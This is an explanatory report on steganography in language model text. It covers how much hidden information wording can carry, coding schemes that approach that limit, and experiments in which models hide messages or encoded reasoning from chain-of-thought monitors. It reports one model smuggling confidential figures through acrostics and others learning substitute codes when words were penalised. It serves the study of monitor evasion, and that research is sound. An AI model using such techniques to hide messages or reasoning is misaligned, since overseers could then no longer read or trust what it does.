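# Hidden information in the wording of language model text: how much fits, how to remove it and how to detect it

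## What it means for a text to carry hidden information

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside an ordinary-looking text, picture or recording. The standard formulation is the prisoners' problem, which the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons posed in 1983. Alice and Bob are in separate cells and want to plan an escape. They may write to each other, but a warden reads every letter before delivering it and will put them both in solitary confinement if anything is in cipher. Encryption alone does not help them, because it hides what a message means but not that a secret message exists. They have to hide the plan in letters that look ordinary.

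Alice is the sender and Bob the receiver. The hidden message is the payload, and its size is measured in bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. Bob recovers the payload from a letter using a code he shares with Alice, which is a rule for turning the wording back into the message. Ross Anderson's *Stretching the Limits of Steganography* adopts a convention from cryptography, in which the warden knows the general method and the prisoners' safety depends entirely on a secret key that only they hold. This warden knows more than someone who monitors a language model, who usually has no description of the method, if there is one.

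Simmons was thinking of sensors that the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to put in each other's nuclear facilities. The sensors would report, for example, the number of missiles but not their location, and each side had to work out how the other's equipment might send the forbidden information without being detected. The sender in this case was a machine with a legitimate job, so it resembles a language model more closely than the two convicts do.

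A passive warden reads letters and either delivers or blocks them, while an active warden changes them before delivering them. American postal censors in the Second World War were active wardens. Anderson describes how they deleted the X's that lovers wrote for kisses, moved the hands of watches in the mail and reworded telegrams. One censor changed "father is dead" to "father is deceased", which drew the reply "is father dead or deceased?" The new wording kept the meaning, but the reply suggests that the exact word had mattered. For text written by a model, a monitor that reads it and raises an alarm is a passive warden, and a program that rewrites it before anyone uses it is an active one.

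### How a language model chooses its words

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (Yan, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the model uses the text so far to compute a score for every token in its fixed vocabulary. It turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing each result by the sum of the results. It then draws the next token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process.

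The random draw between possible next words leaves room for a payload. Suppose a model describing a dog is equally likely to write "big" or "large", and either word would serve the reader equally well. A receiver who knows that "big" stands for yes and "large" for no can get a yes-or-no answer from the choice, while other readers learn only the dog's size.

Entropy measures this room for choice. It is the average number of bits needed to identify which of the possible texts or tokens was produced. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit per flip, while a coin that lands heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits because its result is easier to predict. Similarly, the token after "the United States of" is almost always the same, so it has very little entropy, while the opening word of an essay could be many things. Entropy is an upper limit on the payload but a poor estimate of it, because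 part of a text's entropy comes from what the writer has to convey.

In ordinary use, a program outside the neural network draws each token from the probabilities the network produces. The generative schemes that Yan and colleagues survey control this step and use the payload to select the token. A model acting on its own doesn't control the draw and can only raise the probability of the word it needs beforehand. Results on how much software can hide with the help of a language model therefore don't yet establish how much a model can hide by itself.

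### Three places for a payload

Defences differ in which part of a text they reach, so it helps to sort payloads by where they sit.

| Place | What can vary | Example | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below the word | Characters, spacing, layout, token boundaries | Two spaces after a full stop where one would do | Unchanged |
| In the wording | Choice of words, sentence structure, order | "Deceased" for "dead" | Unchanged |
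| In the content | Which facts, examples, numbers or steps appear | Which of several equally good examples an answer gives | Changed |

The top two rows together make up the surface form of a text, which is everything about it that can change without changing its meaning.

Hiding information in units smaller than a word is an old technique and easy to overlook. Anderson repeats a story, qualified with "apparently", that Margaret Thatcher grew so tired of cabinet leaks that she had the government's word processors encode the user's identity in the spacing between words. Language models add a variant that has no counterpart on paper, because they can produce the same string of letters as one token or as two shorter ones. The two versions look identical, and another reader who receives only the characters will split them into tokens afresh. The model that is still writing, however, reads its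 own tokens exactly as it produced them. A model could therefore use token boundaries to leave information for itself, though they are a poor way to send it to another reader.

Hidden information is hardest to remove when it is in a text's content. Anderson gives the example of a mapmaker who draws a small map from a larger one and has to decide which bends of the coastline to keep. Many selections are equally correct, so the choice among them can carry hidden information. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel (2026) built a similar task for language models in *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard*. The model tries several ways of packing weighted items into a knapsack and reports the best one. There is no single correct set of packings to try, so the model's attempts can encode a number while every sentence reads as honest work. A faithful paraphrase of the answer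 keeps the packings and therefore doesn't remove the number.

The boundary between wording and content is blurred. The order of items in a list is part of the content when the list is a ranking, but is only wording when the order doesn't matter. Whether two texts mean the same thing depends on what the reader needs from them, so anyone designing a defence meant to preserve meaning has to decide what counts as the same meaning for each kind of text.

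### Messages to others and notes to itself

A payload may be a message to a person, a different model, or another copy of the model that wrote the text. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test in which an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, smuggled out confidential figures using acrostics, image captions and other means.

The other use concerns the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) describes how a model could store an intermediate step by choosing between phrasings that look equally good to the user, then decode it later in the text to reach a more accurate answer. The paper calls this encoded reasoning, a term it credits to Lanham and colleagues. In this case, Alice and Bob are the same model at two points in the same text.

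A model that reads its own text doesn't need a code agreed on beforehand, since the same weights do both the writing and the reading. But reasoning in code is harder than passing a message, which only requires the model to copy a value it already has into the wording. To reason in code, the model has to work out a value, disguise it, read it back and use it to work out the next one, while producing a sensible text about something else. When Schulz and colleagues compared the two abilities, models learned to pass messages far more readily.

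Papers in this field use "encoded reasoning" in different senses. Schulz and colleagues use it for reasoning in an openly illegible format, and call the disguised kind "steganographic reasoning". From here on, this report follows Roger and Greenblatt in using "encoded reasoning" for the disguised kind. Openly garbled reasoning is also a problem, but a different one, because the warden can see it. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention that an OpenAI report on misbehaving agents printed "plain-language interpretations" beside excerpts from the agents' reasoning, presumably because few readers could have followed the originals.

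### Reasoning that is not in the text at all

Encoded reasoning is different from reasoning that a model never writes down, though people often confuse the two. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains when reasoning has to be written. Nearly all leading models are Transformers, which process each token in one pass through a fixed stack of layers. A result from a late layer can reach an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token back in. A long enough series of steps, each depending on the one before, therefore has to pass through the text, while a short series can be completed within the stack without being written.

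The amount of reasoning that models can do without writing it down has grown quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, and *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate of how long a task it can complete half the time with no written reasoning, probably one that takes a person 15 to 40 minutes.

Readers can easily mistake unwritten reasoning for steganography, as a case in the OpenAI system card shows. Evaluators asked GPT-6 Astra which official was nicknamed the "masked man on the white horse", and told it not to think about the question in its chain of thought. It wrote about sunlight on a wooden desk, a ceramic mug and dust in the air, and then gave the right answer. These details almost certainly had no hidden meaning. Answering only required recalling a fact, and OpenAI found that when a task did require written reasoning, Astra seemed unable to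 hide that reasoning in unrelated text.

Some research models replace written steps with internal numerical states that the model feeds back to itself. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) notes that these approaches all give up a directly readable trace. According to Davies and Bearman, nobody has confirmed that a frontier model works this way. They do cite press reports that Astra has a "looped" design, which keeps the chain of thought but lets the model do more reasoning without it. OpenAI has not categorically confirmed those reports. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* notes that some researchers use "neuralese" to mean long chains of internal activations, while others mean an alien language made of tokens. Editing the model's text could interfere with the token language but would not affect the activations.

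A chain of thought can also misstate the reasons for an answer without containing a hidden code. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, evaluators made a controlled change that shifted Astra's answers, but the rationale in the chain of thought looked independent of the change. A decoding key would not help a reader find the real influence here, because it is absent from the text.

Davies and Bearman class steganography as one of three ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, meaning that it does not reflect the computation behind the answer. The other two are after-the-fact justification and "scaffolding", where the model benefits from the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens but the tokens do not reflect that computation. Schulz and colleagues treat steganographic reasoning as separate from unfaithfulness. This separation is more useful for choosing a defence, because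 only steganography stores information in the choice of words. Rewording a chain of thought may destroy a code, but it does not correct a false rationale or remove reasoning that happens inside the network.

### Why developers rely on monitors that read for meaning

A semantic monitor is a person or model that judges a text by its meaning. Most monitors that developers run on chains of thought are of this type. A second model reads the reasoning and flags signs of misbehaviour. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues gave an early demonstration in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*. They had GPT-4o read the reasoning of o3-mini, a stronger model, and look for cases where o3-mini exploited flaws in a coding task to earn its reward. Reading the reasoning could work far better than watching actions and outputs alone. Some misbehaviour barely shows in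 actions; for example, a model that fails a safety test on purpose looks much like one that cannot do better.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist Pachocki (2026) calls this kind of monitoring the company's "primary bet" for checking whether alignment training has worked. The argument depends on how OpenAI trains its models. If training rewards the outcome and never grades the reasoning, the model has no direct incentive to keep bad intentions out of its chain of thought. Pachocki also says the method is becoming less effective because reasoning now mixes with conversation and tool use that developers do have to supervise, models are getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and models can do more without writing out their reasoning. None of these is steganography, though models with better control over their reasoning would presumably find it easier.

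*A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (2026) points out that all such monitoring assumes models put their reasoning in a form outsiders can understand. Schulz and colleagues describe a safety argument that depends on this assumption: if a dangerous task requires long written reasoning, and the chain of thought contains none, then the model is not carrying out the task. The argument fails if the model can do the same reasoning in text that appears to be about another subject. Schulz and colleagues know of no production model that has done so, and OpenAI reports no evidence of it in Astra. OpenAI's result is stronger evidence because its evaluators deliberately pushed the model to evade monitoring. Finding nothing in routine monitoring would be much weaker evidence, since a reader who goes by the meaning would miss well-disguised reasoning.

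## How many bits the wording of a text could carry

### Why entropy is the ceiling

Suppose a model's next token will be one of four, with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. Identifying a token of probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits, so the most likely token takes one bit, the next takes two, and the other two take three each. The entropy is the average of these figures, weighted by probability: 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits.

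A program can use a payload to choose among the four tokens without changing how often each one appears. The payload has to look like fair coin flips, but encryption gives any message that property. If the next bit of the payload is 0, the program writes the most likely token. If the next bits are 10, it writes the second most likely, and 110 and 111 stand for the two least likely. Random bits start with 0 half the time, with 10 a quarter of the time, and with 110 or 111 an eighth of the time each, so every token keeps its usual frequency. Each token carries one, two or three bits of the payload, or 1.75 on average.

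No code can carry more bits per token without changing how often each token appears. The receiver sees only the text, and on average a text can't convey more bits than it takes to identify it. The sender could reach two bits per token by using all four tokens equally often, but the rare tokens would then appear twice as often as they should, and a warden could notice this by counting.

In theory, the number of hidden bits can approach the ceiling set by the entropy. *Constructing Perfect Steganographic Systems* (2008) gives a method that achieves this as texts get longer, without changing the text's statistics at all. It works for any source in which each symbol depends on a limited number of earlier ones.

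### Two definitions of undetectable

The standard measure of how well a payload blends in comes from work that Christian Cachin first presented in 1998. Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, treats the warden's job as a statistical test between two explanations for the same text. Let P(x) be the probability of text x when the sender is writing normally, and Q(x) its probability when the sender is hiding something. The relative entropy between the two is

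D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ [P(x) / Q(x)],

where the sum runs over all possible texts. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. Cachin calls a scheme with zero relative entropy perfectly secure, because a warden who reads the text can then do no better than one who guesses without reading it.

In the toy case, the sender who used all four tokens equally often gained a quarter of a bit per token. The relative entropy is also exactly a quarter of a bit per token, which is enough for the warden to catch the sender if the text is long enough. If the warden accepts a fixed rate of false alarms, the chance of missing the hidden message shrinks exponentially with the length of the text, and it shrinks faster when the relative entropy per token is higher. At a quarter of a bit, the chance of a miss eventually halves with about every four extra tokens.

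Cachin's warden knows the distributions of both ordinary text and text with hidden messages, has unlimited computing power and lacks only the secret key. A proof of security under this definition is only as reliable as its model of what people expect to see. In Cachin's own example, a prisoner sends encrypted strings of random bits. The scheme would be perfectly secure if random bits were normal in that prison, but no warden would let such letters through.

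Hopper, Langford and von Ahn (2002), in *Provably Secure Steganography*, define security against a warden with a realistic amount of computing time. The warden may first collect as many samples of ordinary text as he likes. He then gets access to a machine that either hides messages he chooses or ignores them and produces ordinary text, and he has to say which machine it is. A scheme is secure if no such warden can do noticeably better than chance. Hopper and colleagues proved that secure schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption.

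This definition allows differences between the two kinds of text, as long as finding them would take too much computation. The sender also needs to know less, and only has to be able to draw samples of ordinary text. But the proof assumes a perfect sampler, one that can return to any point in a text and draw a fresh continuation. Hopper and colleagues point out that a human writer may not be able to do this. Their proof also requires that no possible next block of text has a probability of one half or more, and much ordinary prose doesn't meet this condition when each block is a single word.

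Kaptchuk, Jois and colleagues identified these obstacles in *Meteor* (2021) when they asked why nobody had a practical scheme for realistic text. Language models remove the first obstacle, because a program can stop a model at any token, read the exact probabilities and restart from that point any number of times.

### How near software has come to the ceiling

Real probabilities are rarely powers of one half, so the simple code in the toy case would waste capacity or distort the frequencies. Arithmetic coding, a method from data compression, avoids most of the waste. It treats the whole payload as a point on a line from 0 to 1 and gives each possible next token a stretch of the line as wide as its probability. The program writes the token whose stretch contains the point, divides that stretch among the possible next tokens in the same way, and continues until the text is enough to identify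 the payload. A likely token has a wide stretch, so writing it narrows down the payload only a little and carries few bits.

*Neural Linguistic Steganography* (Ziegler, Deng and Rush, 2019) combined this method with GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The researchers gave GPT-2 the first three sentences of news articles and had it write the next one. When they left the model's probabilities unmodified, the relative entropy between normal and payload-carrying text was practically zero, at 0.00000004 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). For comparison, they cite an older method that edits existing text and fits about two bits into a tweet.

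The scheme imitated GPT-2 best at around four bits per word, but its sentences passed as human to readers only at about one bit per word, with the model restricted to safer choices. At higher rates, readers were reacting to GPT-2's own poor writing. A scheme that copies a model perfectly may therefore be obvious to a warden who expects human writing, even though a warden who expects that model's output could not detect it.

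Later work tried to remove the remaining distortion while keeping the capacity. Yan and Murawaki (2026), in *Efficient Provably Secure Linguistic Steganography via Range Coding*, compared the main schemes by hiding random 128-bit payloads in continuations of web text. The table gives their results for GPT-2 and Llama-2-7b, a larger and better model from 2023. Distortion is the relative entropy per token on GPT-2.

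| Scheme | Distortion (bits per token) | GPT-2: payload (bits per token) | GPT-2: share of entropy | Llama-2-7b: payload (bits per token) | Llama-2-7b: share of entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arithmetic coding (2019) | 0.002 | 5.86 | 99.8% | 3.53 | 100.3% |
| Meteor, sorted version (2021) | 0.041 | 4.77 | 82.1% | 2.89 | 81.8% |
| iMEC (2023) | 0 | 4.16 | 71.4% | 2.48 | 72.4% |
| Discop, sorted version (2023) | 0 | 5.58 | 95.2% | 3.33 | 95.7% |
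| SparSamp (2025) | 0 | 5.74 | 96.8% | 3.38 | 98.1% |
| Yan and Murawaki (2026) | 0 | 5.93 | 100.0% | 3.57 | 101.4% |

Some shares exceed 100% because of sampling noise, since each figure averages a finite number of texts. The distortion for arithmetic coding is much larger than Ziegler and colleagues found, apparently because limited numerical precision matters more when each step is examined separately.

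The schemes fall short for different reasons. Meteor handles each token separately and discards the leftover fraction of a bit. iMEC uses couplings, which pair two random quantities so that each keeps its own distribution. *Computing Low-Entropy Couplings for Large-Support Distributions* (2024) gives theorems showing that a scheme is perfectly secure only if it comes from a coupling of payload and text, and that it carries the most when that coupling has the lowest possible entropy. Finding that coupling exactly is impractical for large problems. According to *Provable Secure Steganography Based on Adaptive Dynamic Sampling* (2025), the best fast methods come within one bit of the minimum entropy, so they steadily lose capacity.

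Discop makes several shifted copies of the model's probabilities and uses the payload to choose which copy to draw from. When one token is far more likely than the rest, the copies overlap on it, so the receiver cannot tell which copy the sender used, and the program must hide fewer bits there. The rate of the basic version depends on the probability of the most likely token, and in the toy case it would be one bit instead of 1.75. The basic version used only about 40% of the entropy, but sorting the tokens into a tree first raised this to 95%.

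SparSamp loses a few percent by spacing out its random numbers so that different payloads rarely land on the same token. Yan and Murawaki avoid this loss by treating the payload as one large number and narrowing a range until it contains only that number. Classifiers they trained to detect the resulting text scored between 48% and 53%, where guessing would score 50%.

A program with full access to the model can now hide about as much information in text as theory allows. A 128-bit payload, the size of a common encryption key, fits into about 22 tokens of GPT-2 text or 36 tokens of Llama-2-7b text. Llama-2-7b, the more capable model, fits fewer bits into each token because it is less uncertain about what comes next. The average entropy in these tests was 5.9 bits per token for GPT-2, 4.6 for the mid-sized OPT-1.3b and 3.5 for Llama-2-7b. Llama-2-7b divides text into tokens differently from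 GPT-2, so the comparison is rough.

### The square-root law for imperfect schemes

A scheme with zero relative entropy can hide bits at a steady rate for as long as the text continues. Even a slight distortion of the text rules this out, because evidence of the hidden bits accumulates as the text gets longer.

Suppose a sender hides r bits per token, and this shifts the word frequencies by an amount proportional to r. For small shifts, the relative entropy per token grows with the square of the shift, so the total over n tokens is proportional to n × r². To keep that total below a fixed limit, the sender has to reduce r in proportion to 1/√n. The payload, n × r, then grows only in proportion to √n.

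This is the square-root law, which *The square root law of steganographic capacity* tested on real hiding methods. In an example from *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021), a cover four times as large holds only twice as many bits at the same risk of detection, so the safe rate per element halves. A sender who keeps hiding bits at a constant rate will almost certainly get caught eventually, according to *Information Forensics and Security* (2023), a review of the field.

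Under the square root law, a hundred times as many transcripts can carry only ten times as much hidden information without detection, so pooling transcripts helps a monitor catch it. Pooling only works if the monitor tests all the transcripts together and has a good idea of what the text would look like with nothing hidden in it.

The law is not universal, though. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) advises taking it "with a pinch of salt", because the proofs of the law cover restricted classes of schemes and other reasonable models allow the payload to grow in proportion to length. *The square root law of steganography* (Ker, 2017) describes it as a robust rule of thumb for imperfect schemes. The dispute is mostly about whether perfect schemes are realistic. *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* argues that they are unrealistic for complex material such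 as digital media, because neither the sender nor the warden knows exactly how ordinary examples are distributed.

That argument is convincing for photographs but much weaker for text that everyone expects a language model to write. Yan and Murawaki divide the difference between text with hidden information and ordinary text into the gap between the language model and the text people expect, and the gap that the hiding method adds. Their scheme removes the second gap. When the expected text is the model's own output, the first gap is zero too, and the warden can no longer rely on the square-root law. The law is probably a better guide for a model that hides information without such software, since the model would have to keep its word frequencies normal without exact control over them.

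### What it costs to survive editing

All the rates above assume that the receiver gets the text unchanged. In an ordinary language model, the probabilities for each token depend on every token before it. If a warden changes one word, the receiver's copy of the model computes different probabilities from that point on, so the rest of the payload decodes to meaningless bits.

*STEAD* (Qi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using a diffusion language model, which starts from a row of blanks and fills in several at a time instead of writing from left to right. Words filled in at the same step do not depend on each other, so damage to one leaves the others readable. STEAD writes the same few bits at three or more positions filled in the same step, and the receiver takes a majority vote. The most predictable position in each group limits how many bits the group can carry, and steps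 without enough suitable positions carry no hidden bits.

Robustness greatly reduces capacity. STEAD hides 84 bits per 1,000 tokens in text with 7.78 bits of entropy per token, about 1.1% of the ceiling. An earlier robust scheme, PSARS, hides about 14 bits per 1,000 tokens at 3.48 bits of entropy per token, or 0.4%. The two run on different models, so these percentages are a fairer comparison than the raw rates. When STEAD's model is restricted to its more likely words, as developers often do, the rate falls to 33 bits per 1,000 tokens.

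In return, the payload can survive moderate tampering. When Qi and colleagues replaced a tenth of the words with synonyms, STEAD still recovered the payload correctly more than 80% of the time, while schemes without error correction failed almost completely.

This is a weaker property than surviving a paraphrase. Qi and colleagues define tampering as a limited number of token substitutions, insertions and deletions. Their guarantee holds only if the edited share of the text is less than half the share taken up by the smallest group of payload positions. It therefore never covers a rewrite that changes half the tokens or more, and in practice the limit is much lower because each group is only a small part of the text. A paraphraser that rebuilds every sentence far exceeds that limit.

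### The room in real answers

Roger and Greenblatt measured the entropy of whole answers from Llama2-7B-Chat, a version of Llama-2-7b trained for conversation. They took one answer to each question and added up the entropy of the model's next-token probabilities at every position. On AlpacaEval, a varied set of instructions, the average answer had 783 bits of entropy in 1,274 bytes, or about 615 bits per 1,000 bytes, where a byte is roughly one character. The rate was slightly higher on AQUA-RAT, a set of maths questions, where the average answer had 521 bits in 807 bytes, or about 646 bits per 1,000 bytes.

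Computers normally store a plain English character in eight bits, so 783 bits could hold a note of about 98 characters, a thirteenth of the length of the answer containing it. For encoded reasoning, numbers are a better measure of capacity than letters. A whole number between 1 and 1,000 takes about ten bits, so an average answer could in principle hold more than seventy such numbers.

These totals include choices of content, such as which restaurant to recommend, as well as choices of wording. A defence that changes only the wording should be judged against the smaller number of bits that the wording carries, but that number can't be worked out from the total. Paraphrasing experiments give a more direct estimate of how much hidden information remains after rewording.

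### The room in a chain of thought

Chains of thought are more predictable per token than the web text in the steganography tests. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured the entropy of more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, produced while working on problems from a mathematics competition. About half (50.64%) had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% had one above 0.672. The paper doesn't state whether the unit is bits or nats, but either way four tokens in five had less than one bit of entropy.

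These thresholds show how unevenly the room for hidden information is spread across tokens. The most predictable half of the tokens can hold at most about 4% of the total entropy. The least predictable fifth must hold at least 40%, and probably holds much more, because the calculation uses the lowest possible entropy for every token in that group.

The uncertain tokens are often words that connect one piece of reasoning to the next, such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". The preceding text nearly determines word endings, fragments of code and parts of formulas. Changing those tokens to hide information would produce misspellings or broken formulas, so most of the capacity for hidden information is in a minority of words that a monitor could list in advance.

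Using those words for a payload would risk harming the model's reasoning, because many of them determine where the reasoning goes next. Wang and colleagues call them forks. When they made the model less random only at the forks, it solved fewer problems, whereas making it less random at the other tokens did much less harm. A code that forced a "however" where the model would otherwise have written "thus" could change the direction of the reasoning. Some connecting words are interchangeable, but the entropy figures do not separate these from the words that affect the reasoning.

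Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and gets a reward for correct answers, seems to leave this pattern largely in place. When Wang and colleagues trained the larger Qwen3-14B this way, about 87% of the positions where it was most uncertain (the top fifth) were the same before and after training. This result covers one family of models and one kind of training, which did not reward hiding information.

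Even a little entropy per token adds up over a long text. By the same thresholds, the Qwen3-8B data had an average entropy of at least 0.137 bits per token, so a chain of thought of 10,000 tokens would have more than 1,300 bits. This is far more than a model would need to record a few intermediate results, so predictability alone does not make a long chain of thought safe.

### Why a model may not reach the ceiling

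The programs that come close to the ceiling have advantages that a model writing on its own lacks. They read the exact probability of every token, do high-precision arithmetic on those probabilities and share a secret key with the receiver. The receiver also has to run the same model on the same prompt. Yan and colleagues list several ways this fails even for software. For example, the receiver's copy of the model may split the text into different tokens, or the two computers may calculate slightly different numbers.

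Roger and Greenblatt built their own hiding schemes as programs to get a cautious estimate of what a model might do, reasoning that a human-designed scheme can involve many steps of computation and hundreds of hours of experimentation. They warn that the estimate could still be too low, since a model with long training might find codes that rely on regularities of language no human programmer has noticed.

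Another problem with using a model's own token entropy as the ceiling is that it can miss a payload the model worked out for itself. The entropy is the right limit for a program that brings in a payload from outside. But suppose a model has settled a yes-or-no question and writes "large" instead of "big" to record the answer. It then gives "large" a probability close to one, so the measured entropy at that token is close to zero, but a receiver who knows the code and not the answer still learns a full bit. The same would hold for a model that always writes its most likely token and so makes no random choices. For a model under suspicion, it is safer to estimate the capacity from how much ordinary answers to the same question vary, for instance by using a different model's probabilities.

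If the upper limit on hidden information is low enough, experiments on models can be unnecessary. When a system passes on only a "yes" or a "no", the wording of each reply carries at most one bit, however capable the model is. Few useful texts are that short. A chain of thought can have room for hundreds or thousands of bits, and only experiments can show how much of that room models can use.

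## Whether models can use that room to reason or pass messages

### What an experiment has to show

The simplest test of message passing gives one model a message to hide in an answer and asks a second model to recover it. Tailor, Pan and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond End-to-End Recovery* that this test can mislead in both directions. They asked three models to hide messages in a total of 7,200 answers, then searched the answers with both a program and a receiver model. In 168 cases, the program reconstructed a message that the receiver had missed.

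A receiver that guesses well can also seem to recover more bits from a text than the text holds. When the researchers edited 58 answers so that the hidden message changed by one character, Gemini 3.5 Flash still returned the original message 44 times and the edited one only four times. When they replaced the whole message, it returned the new one in 48 of 49 cases, so it was using the text. Most likely it treated the one-character changes as misspellings and corrected them.

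The number of messages recovered depends heavily on which model receives them. Given the same 158 answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 157 messages, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 19 and Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered one. Gemini had written 153 of those answers, which may have helped. In a separate set of 72 answers, Claude Haiku recovered 5 messages at first and 57 once the researchers explained how to extract the hidden symbols. Asking another model to find hidden messages in text is therefore likely to miss some.

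Finding correct hidden values in the text isn't enough to show encoded reasoning, because the model may have worked them out internally and then written them down without ever using them. Schulz and colleagues therefore compare the model's accuracy when it writes the hidden values with its accuracy when it answers immediately, with no written steps. If writing the values doesn't raise accuracy, the model probably isn't using them. A more direct test is to change one hidden value partway through and let the model continue. If the model is relying on the text, the error will carry over into the later values.

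Whether a model needs to write notes also depends on the task. A Transformer can in principle keep a running total and report whether it is odd or even without notes, because it can process all the inputs in parallel. Schulz and colleagues also used a shell game, in which a ball starts under one of five cups and the model has to follow it through a series of moves. Under a standard conjecture in complexity theory, no network with a fixed number of layers can do this for arbitrarily long sequences without writing down where the ball is. This doesn't rule out a model following a short sequence, such as ten moves, internally.

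Finally, the text has to look as if it is about something else. If a reader can follow the steps from the meaning of the text, the model is reasoning openly, even if the wording is unusual.

### Why hiding a calculation is harder than hiding a message

Schulz and colleagues suspect that encoded reasoning is harder than passing a message because the model has to read the last hidden value, compute and hide the next one, and continue the cover text, all in one pass through its layers. They did not design their experiments to test this explanation, but their results fit it.

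In one set of experiments, they fine-tuned six models on answers in which a program had inserted the correct hidden values. This training shows the model exactly what to write, so a failure can't be due to the model never discovering the code. The table gives the number of training steps each model needed to get 95% of the hidden values right. For models that never reached 95%, it gives the length of the run and the final accuracy. Guessing would score 33% on the running total, which is taken modulo 3 here, and 20% on the shell game.

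| Model | Running total: message | Running total: reasoning | Shell game: message | Shell game: reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 500 | 10,200 | 700 | Not in 1,400 (40%) |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 | 500 | 2,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not in 10,000 (39%) | 800 | 1,900 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 | 300 | 900 |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not in 21,000 (52%) | 1,900 | Not in 19,000 (50%) |
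| Inkling | 1,000 | Not in 2,000 (36%) | No run | No run |

Where models did learn to reason in disguise, they needed 2.4 to 20 times as much training as they needed to pass a message. The failures of Inkling and of Qwen on the shell game are weaker evidence than the others, because those runs stopped after only twice as much training as messaging had needed. When they had no cover text to write, all the models learned to reason in an openly illegible code within 200 steps. Reasoning in code and hiding a message in cover text are therefore each fairly easy to learn, but models have difficulty doing both at once.

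The knapsack task supports the same explanation. Any packing is acceptable, so the model has nothing else to compute at the points where it hides a value. The later experiments show that models learn to disguise their reasoning far more easily in that setting.

### The first experiments

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for encoded reasoning in a model that nobody had taught to encode it. They tested a 175-billion-parameter model on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. A second model, which could not see the question, reworded the first part of the reasoning, and the original model continued from there and gave its answer. The researchers let the original model write the last steps because those almost always state the answer, so rewording them would prove nothing. Accuracy stayed about the same on almost every task,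 so the exact phrasing probably did not carry information the model needed.

On most of these tasks, however, the test had little chance of finding anything, because written reasoning gave little benefit that rewording could remove. Written reasoning raised accuracy by 15 percentage points on algebra problems, but by less than five points on six of the other sets, and it lowered accuracy on the eighth. The chains of thought were also short, averaging four sentences. The result is reasonably good evidence about one 2023 model doing algebra, but much weaker evidence about current models that write thousands of tokens before answering.

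In the same year, Roger and Greenblatt taught GPT-3.5 a very simple form of encoded reasoning. They fine-tuned it to answer political questions in line with the user's views, which it had to infer. Users gave their year of birth and said whether they liked the president elected when they were a certain age. To find the user's side, the model had to add that age to the birth year and recall who won that year's election.

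Each of the 2,000 training examples began with one of 18 bland sentences, one for every US presidential election from 1952 to 2020. The opening sentence encoded the election year, which the model could then use to pick its answer. This raised agreement with the user's views to 80%, from 54% for a model that answered directly. To test whether the extra words alone had helped, Roger and Greenblatt trained another model to begin with an opening chosen at random. It did no better than the model that answered directly. In two of the six runs where the opening encoded the year, the model did not learn to use the code accurately.

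This is encoded reasoning, but nearly the easiest kind. The opening carries about 4.2 bits, and the model stores only one intermediate result. The model also has to find the election year before it writes anything, so it never has to calculate while writing about an unrelated topic.

### What happens when training penalises certain words

Neither experiment shows whether a model would develop a code without being given one. In *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*, Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) tested this with reinforcement learning on small models. The models earned a reward for a correct answer but lost some of it whenever their chain of thought contained a string from a forbidden list, made up of strings a model would normally need for the task.

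When the list of banned strings for a multiplication task contained only the asterisk, the model wrote "times" instead. After the researchers banned that and several other terms, the model switched to a mathematical symbol for multiplication. With about 70 strings banned, it used a variant of the asterisk that was missing from the list.

In another task, the model had to track a coin through a series of flips, each described only by whether it landed on the same side as the previous one. After the researchers banned "heads" and "tails", the model used "R" and "L". In other runs, it settled on other pairs of letters.

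To find out whether the model needed these letters, Skaf and colleagues wrote the start of its reasoning, always using the same letter for the first flip. Accuracy fell from 98% to 56% with one letter and 55% with the other. A fixed letter is wrong for about half the problems, and in those cases the model seems to have carried the wrong side through to its answer. When they supplied the same opening without a letter, accuracy stayed at 98%. The model was therefore using the letters as it had used "heads" and "tails" before.

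The third task used stories with questions about what the characters knew or believed, and the penalty applied to characters' names. The model began replacing the names with nicknames, initials and general nouns. It did this even for characters whose names had never appeared in training, and its scores stayed roughly level. Penalizing a few harmless words might therefore teach a model to also replace words that developers care about.

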